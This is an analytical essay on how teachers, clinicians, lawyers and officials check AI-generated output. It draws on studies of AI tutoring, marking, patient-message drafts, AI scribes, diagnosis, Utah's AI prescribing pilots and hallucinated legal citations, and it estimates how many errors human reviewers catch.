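In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which a model advises the tutor, who writes to the student. A tutor who wants help presses a button, sees three suggested replies and can use, edit or ignore them. The trial involved 783 online maths tutors and about 1,000 students, mostly from low-income families, in a large school district in the southern United States. About half the tutors, chosen at random, had the tool.

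Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool, and in 62% when the tutor didn't. With lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. It produced no significant gain on end-of-year tests, but the trial lasted only about two months and students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so a gain would have been hard to detect.

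This arrangement is safer when a tutor is busy. An Eedi tutor in a hurry can approve a draft unread, while a tutor with Tutor CoPilot who has no time to read the suggestions writes a reply without them. Tutors also have much less to check with Tutor CoPilot. They clicked on the tool about once per session on average, whereas LearnLM drafted about eight messages.

The tutors who benefited most may also have been the least able to spot a bad suggestion. Wang and colleagues measured students' learning and tutors' teaching methods, so their results don't show how often tutors passed on a wrong suggestion. In interviews, tutors often complained that the suggestions were too advanced for the student's age. Tutors can easily notice this fault because they know who they are teaching.

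A third arrangement puts people further from the chatbot's answers. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) describes students working with AI tutors while human tutors watch their progress and step in when someone needs help. One tutor can cover many more students this way, but a progress screen will mainly show which students are stuck. A student who has confidently learned something false may not look stuck until the next test.

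### One check for a whole class

Lesson materials are the easiest to review because no student is waiting and checking a handout takes the same effort for 30 readers as for 300.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe an economics course at a British university that gave students AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the lecture slides and readings. Were the definitions the same? Did the diagrams use the course's terms? Could the documents justify each quiz answer? The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release. Producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes, mostly for checking. Over five weeks that came to two and a half hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. (The figures are the assistant's own estimates.)

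Exam marks suggest that the materials, which covered only the second half of the course, helped weaker students. The share of marks below 60% fell from 23.5% the year before to 10.6% in that half, but rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the first half. Dang and Nguyen compare the two changes and estimate an effect of 24.7 percentage points. Nearly half of that comes from the rise in low marks in the first half, which might have happened because students spent their revision time on the topics with better materials. No students received the same materials unchecked, so the study can't separate the value of checking from the value of having a podcast.

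Dang and Nguyen also warn about the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Students said they trusted the label because they knew the teaching assistant. If the department later produces three times as much material without giving the assistant more time, the label will look the same even though the assistant has less time to check each item.

School teachers have to check whether a chatbot's answers fit the textbook and syllabus, as well as whether they are true. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. One asked for a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. Another warned that ChatGPT could explain a topic in far more depth than the syllabus required. Such explanations may be correct and still harm a student whose exam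 follows a particular book. A teacher can catch these mismatches quickly by comparing the answer with the textbook.

A teacher also needs to know the subject. One experienced science teacher twice tried to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and both lessons failed. The teacher then went back to the textbook, and the next attempt worked. The teacher's rule is now to read the textbook first and use AI only after understanding the topic.

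Maths questions can be slow to check even for someone who knows the subject. *VeriMath* (2026), which tested software for writing and checking questions for Vietnam's grade 12 curriculum, found many subtle errors that matter for teaching. For example, a question may have two right answers, and a teacher will find the second only by working through the problem. *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) notes that inspecting AI-made diagrams by eye took teachers sustained mental effort. Software can do some of the checking. In *TeachMateGPT* (2026), which involved only three teachers, automatic checks against the source text reliably flagged problems of structure and notation, while the teachers judged things like whether a scenario was realistic.

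It is still unclear how much time teachers save once they check a chatbot's output properly. Dang and Nguyen cite a randomised trial in which ChatGPT cut teachers' weekly planning time by 31% with no detectable loss of quality, but they point out that the trial had no verification step. A teacher who normally plans for five hours a week would save about 93 minutes at that rate. Two careful half-hour checks would reduce that saving to 33 minutes.

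### Why marking is harder to check

A teacher can check one worksheet for a whole class, but each student's essay needs its own check. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a marking tool in an American economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. Each essay had about 35 criteria, such as whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each criterion, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met it and drafted a comment. The final comment box started empty, so students received only what a teaching assistant put there.

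With the software, the teaching assistants wrote more and longer comments, and a language model scored students' revised essays about five percentage points higher. Students did no better on a later test, and marking took as long as before.

The teaching assistants overruled 11.3% of the software's judgements. An expert who marked 60 of the essays, making 2,100 separate judgements, disagreed with the same kind of software on 15.4% of them. If the software was wrong that often throughout the course, the teaching assistants corrected at most about three quarters of its errors. This estimate is rough because it compares different sets of essays and treats the expert as always right.

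The software's errors were easier to catch when it was too strict than when it was too lenient. If it flagged something as missing from an essay, the teaching assistant could look for it and perhaps find it. If it marked the criterion as met, the teaching assistant had no obvious reason to look. Teaching assistants therefore preferred software that was too strict, and Lu and colleagues recommend making it so. The advice suits comments on a draft, where a needless suggestion takes a student a few minutes to deal with. It suits final marks less well, because a tired marker who approves everything would then fail students who deserved to pass.

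On first drafts, teaching assistants' corrections fell from 4.7 per essay in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer marking criteria, which is plausible, but the same drop would have occurred if the assistants had grown used to approving the software's judgements. It would help to distinguish these explanations if an expert independently assessed both assignments.

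Some marking errors can't be seen in a single piece of work. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks for handwritten university exams. The correlation was 0.97, so the two ranked students almost identically, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average. A teacher who reviews one exam won't notice two thirds of a mark, because two careful teachers could differ by that much. But the same difference could move every student just below a grade boundary over it.

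A school can find this kind of error by marking a sample without AI and comparing the averages. Later review works better than it did for prescriptions, because the school can correct the marks before anyone relies on them. The same method could expose unfairness to particular groups, which a teacher reading a single essay might miss because the low mark can seem reasonable. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two older models gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing.

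According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement between AI and human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Schools therefore can't assume that another institution's results apply to them, and a department that changes its model or prompt needs a new sample.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests having several models mark each answer and sending a person only those on which the models disagree most. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses errors that the models share. The same study found that models rely heavily on the reference solution they receive. If that solution contains a mistake, they may all mark a correct answer wrong, and the answer would not be sent to a person.

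Being able to check AI marking doesn't always make teachers willing to use it. Several government-school teachers in Farooq's study refused to let AI mark quizzes even though they had the answer keys. They thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort. The stakes are also higher for marking than for a worksheet, and some laws set extra requirements for AI used to grade or admit students.

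### Practising with nobody watching

Most homework has no reviewer except the student. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what students learn when they practise maths with a chatbot. They ran the experiment in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with only a textbook and notes. All of them then took a test without AI.

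KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did no better or worse on the test.

A chatbot can cause this kind of harm without making an error. A student who copies a correct solution gets the problem right without practicing how to solve it. So the students could still have done worse on the test even if a teacher had checked every answer for accuracy. A reviewer here needs to look for messages that give too much away, which LearnLM's instructions also prohibited. The hint version avoided the harm without a human reviewer, but it didn't improve test scores.

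Newer chatbots are designed to make students do more of the thinking. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that when students had a general-purpose chatbot, only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The paper considers an AI tutor that responds to each student mistake with questions that lead to a correct answer. Students working alone with such a tutor still have to notice the tutor's own errors.

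### Why a novice can't check

Students ask for explanations because they lack the knowledge of the subject they would need to check them. In a university course that replaced lectures with weekly tests and AI help, 7 of 18 students said they could tell only sometimes or rarely when an AI explanation was wrong, according to *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026). The other 11 may have overestimated their ability, since they wouldn't know about the errors they missed.

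In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), students watched a lecture on mostly unfamiliar material and could ask an AI assistant questions. Experts later judged 97.6% of its answers factually correct. Most students reported no errors, and none pointed one out in their messages. There were few errors to find, so this wasn't a demanding test, but the students did miss the ones that were there.

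Students do notice some mistakes. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by a human tutor and five by an AI tutor, such as marking a correct answer wrong or setting a problem that was too easy. The students usually excused the mistakes, especially if the tutor admitted them. Noticing these errors takes no expertise, because students already know when a problem is too easy or that 0.30 euros is the same as 30 cents.

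*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found that some errors in AI feedback on statistics exams were obvious and merely annoying, while others were convincing explanations that would teach a wrong idea. For instance, some feedback treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as interchangeable, without mentioning that Spearman's also works for data that only have an order, such as rankings. A student new to these measures has no reason to question this. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) adds that errors are particularly hard for already confused students to detect, and these students are the most likely to ask.

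More training helps less than people might hope. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% accuracy in complex clinical cases.

Novices can still check an answer if the problem provides its own test. Suppose a chatbot says that the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 4. A student who can't solve the equation can still put 4 in place of x, get 2 instead of 0, and see that 4 is not a solution. A student can also test a computer program by running it. An explanation of why the French Revolution began has no such test, so the student needs a textbook or a teacher.

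Unchecked help may therefore widen the gap between students. Dang and Nguyen argue that strong students can filter out a chatbot's errors, while weak ones either believe them or give up on the tool. They cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got similar advice from an AI mentor. High performers did better with it and low performers did worse, apparently because the two groups chose different advice to act on. Bastani's results suggest that the problem can also reinforce itself, because students who let a chatbot do their practice don't build the knowledge they would need to check it.

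### What guidance asks and what teachers have time for

Official guidance leaves much of the checking to teachers. Under the UK Department for Education's policy on generative AI, the person who produces a document and their institution are responsible for its quality, whatever tool they used. UNESCO's 2023 guidance recommends training for teachers and a minimum age of 13 for students. Kasneci and colleagues, in *ChatGPT for good?* (2023), want schools to put a strong emphasis on critical thinking and fact checking. This advice is sensible, but fact checking takes time as well as skill.

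The expert who judged the 60 economics essays needed more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes per essay. At that pace, a teacher with five classes of 30 would need more than 32 hours, nearly a full working week, to check one AI-marked essay per student. Even with simpler criteria and three minutes per essay, the checking would take seven and a half hours.

Some teachers have far less time than that. One maths teacher in Farooq's study had classes of 50 to 70 students and had lost a month of lessons to duties such as elections, polio campaigns and supervising exams. The teacher expected that colleagues who came back to such a backlog would stop asking whether using AI did harm. School support was a strong theme in the interviews with four of the five private-school teachers, but in none of those with the six government-school teachers. The province had issued no guidance on teachers' use of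 AI.

Schools with little time can make the most of it by sharing the checking. At one school run by a charity, teachers send their AI-assisted work to a coordinator for review. If four teachers use the same worksheet, whoever knows the subject best can check it carefully once, instead of all four checking it in a hurry.

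## Where can clinicians check a chatbot?

Clinicians now check AI output when they answer messages, write notes, make diagnoses and prescribe drugs. How well they can check it depends largely on what other evidence they have. A doctor who signs a visit note can compare it with their memory of the visit, while a doctor who approves a prescription from an acne app has never met the patient and has only photographs and a questionnaire.

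### Drafts that clinicians seldom use

A clinician can compare a drafted reply with the patient's message and medical record. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used activity logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. These professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

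Other health systems had similar results. In the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mostly used between 12% and 20% of drafts, though one system reached 36% after it included nurses. In that system, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

The New York clinicians responded to messages about 6.76% faster with the drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same study, puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message. That implies a typical reply takes about five minutes. If a clinician spends one minute checking a vaccination date in the record, the check takes three times as long as the draft saved.

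The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and clinicians answer 200. If drafts saved 20 seconds on every answer, they would save about 67 minutes in total, but clinicians would lose all of that time if they spent five seconds on each of the 800 unneeded drafts. If drafts saved 20 seconds only on the fifth of answers that used one, they would save about 13 minutes, and clinicians would lose that time by spending one second on each unneeded draft.

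The Dartmouth researchers based their suggestion that editing can take longer than writing on how much a doctor would have to change AI drafts, not on how long the changes would take. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system, and compared AI drafts with replies of the kind doctors would write. They plan to study editing time next.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. A doctor who has to edit 75% may be better off starting again. Burdick's colleagues say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

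The New York and Dartmouth findings can both be right, in part because the studies measure different things. Clinicians also presumably use the drafts that need the least work, so the time they save on those does not reliably predict what they would save on the rest.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts used | Whether clinicians found a draft worth starting from | Whether they checked it |
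| Response time | How quickly a reply went out | Time spent on drafts for unanswered messages |
| Amount of editing | How far the draft was from a doctor's own reply | Time spent reading and looking things up |
| Reported workload | How tiring the work felt | Minutes saved or lost |

In one study covered by Hu and colleagues, clinicians reported less exhaustion, which is a real benefit, although they spent as long as before on reading and writing. But none of these measures includes the errors that clinicians sent to patients, so Biro's experiment with planted errors is still very useful.

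The record also doesn't contain everything a reviewer needs. In one Dartmouth example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The physician could not have arrived at that question by checking the draft against the record line by line, because it required knowing what else causes nausea in a woman of that age.

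### Notes of a conversation the doctor heard

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, and a language model writes a draft note from the transcript. The clinician then edits and approves the note. In *For the record*, a review of this technology, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review makes a meaningful difference, citing a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

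Those figures come from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues of notes dictated by doctors. Speech recognition software produced the first version, and the reviewers included professional transcriptionists. If the percentages refer to notes with at least one significant error, review removed all such errors from about 88% of the flawed notes. By comparison, the physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the errors in drafted messages.

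So people can be very good at correcting a machine's text, but the 2018 task was easier than checking a fluent note from an AI scribe between two appointments, as a doctor might. Transcriptionists are employed to correct the text, and they usually have the recording. Misheard words often make no sense where they appear. Reviewers also had good reason to expect errors, since nearly two thirds of the notes contained a significant one.

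Some transcription errors are easy to spot. O'Kane and colleagues describe software that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Any orthodontist would probably notice that mistake. But if the software writes "LL6" instead of "LR6", it places the problem in a molar on the left of the patient's jaw instead of the right, and the sentence still reads normally.

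The clinician can check such a detail against memory, the patient's chart or the recording, if it still exists. Products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and the review calls automatic deletion preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence for settling a doubt about the note. If the recording is gone, a doctor who leaves the day's notes until evening has to rely on memories of twenty conversations.

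In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. That may still be quicker than typing, and most studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes with a scribe. But O'Kane and colleagues found that the time savings were more consistent in studies with financial ties to the product.

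Omissions are the harder problem. According to the review, 1.47% of sentences in AI notes were hallucinated, and the notes left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers judged 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

The two rates are easy to misread because the hallucination rate is per sentence of the note, while the omission rate is per sentence of the transcript. At these rates, a 30-sentence note from a 150-sentence transcript would contain 0.2 serious hallucinations and 0.9 serious omissions on average. An omission is less likely to be serious than a hallucination, but serious omissions would be over four times as common because the transcript has many more sentences that could be omitted.

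Omissions are also harder to catch, as they are in drafted messages. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the note doesn't mention allergies, nothing on the page reminds the doctor of it. There is also no standard version to compare the note with. When researchers gave different scribes the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them.

Notes written by people also leave out information. In one nursing study, staff left out 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. A direct comparison found that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. So a doctor who reads the AI's draft soon after seeing the patient may well end up with a better note than the doctor or the AI would produce alone.

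### Does a doctor improve the diagnosis?

When a chatbot suggests a diagnosis, the concern is that the reviewer may make a good answer worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the other half had only the references.

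| | Median score per case | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 74% | 565 seconds |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 519 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | Not reported |

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly change the physicians' scores or speed. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it. On these cases, patients would apparently have been better off if the physicians had copied GPT-4's answers.

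A reviewer improves on a model only by correcting more answers than they spoil. Suppose a model is right in 92% of cases and a doctor corrects half of its mistakes, adding four percentage points. Wrongly changing just 4.3% of the model's correct answers would cancel that gain. In Spitzer's study, every group of radiologists with AI help wrongly changed a larger share of correct answers.

Goh's physicians were not really reviewers, because each wrote their own answer and decided what to ask GPT-4, so they may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. When GPT-4 worked alone, it used instructions that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The scoring also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which favours anyone who writes a lot quickly. GPT-4 answered the six cases only three times, so the size of its lead is very uncertain, with a 95% interval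 from 2 to 30 percentage points.

Later research, including Spitzer's 2026 experiment and the 2025 review of 52 studies, has mostly supported the main result. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so their lead on written cases is probably larger now. But the Spanish family doctors who had to question simulated patients did better with an assistant than without one.

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Goh's cases came from real patients, and each included the history, examination findings and laboratory results. Somebody had already decided which questions to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. A chatbot in a clinic has only the information that the patient or doctor gives it. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite an evaluation in which models did well on some final diagnoses but worse at listing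 possible diagnoses from incomplete information.

Toma and Yusupov also argue that a model trained on a population can't provide certainty about an individual. They give the example of software that detects 95% of pneumonia cases on X-rays and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the software will flag 95 of them and 90 patients who don't have it, so a flagged patient has only about an even chance of having it.

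A doctor's experience also comes from other patients, so this argument doesn't by itself favour the doctor. But a doctor can do better than the software by gathering information that the X-ray doesn't contain, such as by taking the flagged patient's temperature and listening to their chest. Relying on a different hunch about the same X-ray may lead the doctor to do worse.

The doctor also takes responsibility for what happens next. If the treatment fails, the doctor can see the patient again, order another test and change the plan. This is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge of the patient's care, but it does not make the doctor's first diagnosis more accurate than the model's. To check a suggested diagnosis properly, the doctor has to question and examine the patient, which takes minutes, or wait for a test, which can take days.

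### A report on the patient's phone

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot where doctors could examine the patient straight away. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China in early 2025. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes while they waited. The chatbot then wrote the specialist a report covering the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

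Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, far too little time to check it, but they then saw the patient and could ask about anything that seemed wrong. When patients had used the chatbot by themselves, consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, versus 4.4 minutes without it. Patients found it easier to communicate, and the specialists rated these reports much more helpful than the usual ones, which gave only age and sex.

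The specialists' notes showed no sign that they were copying the chatbot. The trial was designed to prevent copying: doctors saw the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their own records. This was a sensible and easy precaution, but it means we can't tell from the result what doctors would do with a report on their own screen and a button to accept it.

The specialists may also have adopted the chatbot's ideas without copying its wording. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. In a sample of cases, the diagnosis in the report agreed with the doctor's in 67% and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor had written no diagnosis. We would expect this agreement if the chatbot was usually right, but also if doctors were following it. To tell which, the trial would have needed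 some reports that the doctors couldn't see, as in the Spanish study, or later test results to show who was right.

The trial's main outcomes were time, communication and the helpfulness of the report, so it doesn't show whether patients got better diagnoses. Specialists saved about 76 seconds per consultation. If they did this by not repeating the chatbot's questions, they also lost a chance to discover that an answer was wrong.

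### A hundred acne prescriptions

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes a test of Nolla Health software that issues initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot reduces physician review in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the software's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

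Published accounts of the Utah pilot's stages differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100, and that the last stage uses a 10% sample each month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the second stage covers 500 patients, which could bring the total to 600.

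Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The reviewing physician can check the prescription only against these answers and photographs, which the software also had. The physician can therefore notice that the software misjudged a photograph, but not that the patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne creams.

The app's price starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $2 a minute, as in the earlier example, the lowest monthly fee pays for about two and a half minutes. The company could afford to have a physician glance at each new prescription, but not to have one talk to each patient.

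The pilot also limits the harm an error can do. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the software can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. Even a serious error could not lead it to prescribe a dangerous dose of a heart drug. This limit protects every patient, including those whose prescriptions no physician reads.

How much can the first two stages prove? If the software makes an error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases in a row contain no error is

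(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a physician reviews *n* cases and finds no errors, that is good evidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. So 100 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only a third, as in Biro's experiment, the limits are three times as high.

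| Cases with no error found | Rules out error rates above, if reviewers catch every error | The same, if they catch a third | Chance that no case contained a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |

So even if reviewers found no errors in 500 prescriptions, the error rate could still be 1.8%, or 180 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. A rare but serious fault would probably not appear in the 500 at all. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it clearly would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

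ABC News reports that for the software to advance, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each step in writing. In 100 cases, 95% agreement allows five disagreements, which would not be surprising even if the true disagreement rate were 10%.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because two dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient. State of Utah officials noted that in early data from Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But an agreement rate gives a harmless difference of opinion the same weight as a dangerous mistake. Doctronic therefore also graded the risk of each disagreement and reported to the state that none was above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic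 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The mix of cases matters as much as the number. Doctronic could originally leave prior review after 250 renewals in total, which averaged barely more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs on its list. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This change probably accounts for some of the conflicting reports mentioned earlier. It is an improvement because a hundred correct renewals of a blood pressure drug are little evidence about an antidepressant. The acne pilot has less of this problem, since it covers one condition and a short list of treatments.

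With renewals, a reviewer's evidence can also be out of date. One critic of the pilot told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people seen after six months have often had a change in their medical history or situation. The renewal may still match the original prescription perfectly, so a reviewer would have to ask about such changes.

Evidence will build up slowly once the acne pilot reaches its last stage. The company says the first two stages take at least 12 weeks of the one-year pilot, which leaves about nine months. If the app then handles 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks 10% of them, the physician will read about 900 in that time. If an error occurs in one of every 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 41% chance that none of those 900 will contain it.

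The company says a physician will also review every case with a side effect, whether or not it is in the sample. That should catch a cream that burns a patient's skin, because the patient is likely to report it. It is much less likely to catch another skin disease that the software mistook for acne if the patient decides the cream doesn't work and stops using the app.

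## Where can lawyers and officials check AI-written text?

Doctors can question their patients, but lawyers and officials mostly work from documents. Those documents should make AI-written text easier to check, because a reader can look up a cited case in a legal database or check claims about an asylum interview against the transcript. Lawyers also have opponents who gain by finding their mistakes. Even so, qualified people have signed briefs, prosecution decisions and government reports containing errors that anyone could have found by opening the right document.

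### Invented cases

Lawyers in the US and UK support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, each with a reference that readers can use to find the text. Checking whether a decision exists takes perhaps a minute and requires no legal judgement, so a junior employee could do it for a brief with 30 citations in half an hour.

Courts still receive filings that cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

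The drop to 117 is partly due to cases entering the database late. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the court's decision, about 1,630 of the cases now listed were decided before then, so around 175 had not yet been entered. If as many are missing now, the fourth quarter may turn out no lower than the third. The fall from 462 to 376 is better evidence of a decline, though late additions could shrink that too.

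The database also covers only errors that a court noticed. It generally leaves out mere allegations and includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). In about 60% of the US cases, that person was a self-represented litigant rather than a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

### Who was supposed to look?

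In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a law firm's check of an AI-assisted brief failed despite the firm's precautions. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. As Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

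Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained made-up citations and quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), he had removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. The judge replied that there was nothing to negotiate and later ordered him to pay $2,500, though his clients won the dispute.

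In the first failure, three people shared responsibility for the citations, and the one who signed relied on the other two. The second is harder to excuse because by then he knew which passages were wrong. Deleting quotation marks takes seconds, but reading the cited decisions could have taken hours. Warnings also don't always make lawyers more careful. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited another at the end of the next sentence.

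In an English case, a second official's approval did not catch a fake citation. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, three times, and six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem in October, after the prosecution service sent them the record, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The judges called the senior prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome.

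The prosecution service requires a person to check AI output, as the Ukrainian law newspaper Закон і Бізнес notes in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). But the invented case reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search. A prosecutor who doesn't think of a search result as AI output won't apply a rule about AI output. A rule to look up every cited case, whatever its source, would have covered it. (The service had already had to apologise for two other invented cases, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).)

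Judges have also issued AI-assisted orders without checking them properly. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors such as quotations that were not in the cited decisions. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity to help with a draft. Both offices had a review procedure but issued their orders before carrying it out. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

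In all these cases, someone on the other side eventually checked the text, but that safeguard can fail too. An ABA Journal report quoted by the ethics blogger Currier describes a federal judge in Mississippi who disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a dispute because both had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes.

Most official reports have no opposing party to check them. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its system of welfare penalties, for which it had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. It also contained an invented quotation from a real court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version with 127 references, down from 141, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and refunded the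 last instalment of its fee. Anyone could have exposed the invented book by searching a library catalogue for a minute, but it took a reader who knew the field to think of checking.

Invented references also get past reviewers in science, where nobody is paid to attack a paper's bibliography. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

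### Real cases that don't support the point

The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* as showing that people who manage an organisation's affairs almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation's. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A search would find the case, and a hurried checker would accept the citation.

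| Error | What exposes it | Rough time per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Searching for the reference | 1 minute |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Searching the decision for the words | 2 minutes |
| Real case misdescribed | Reading the decision, or the relevant part | 15 minutes |

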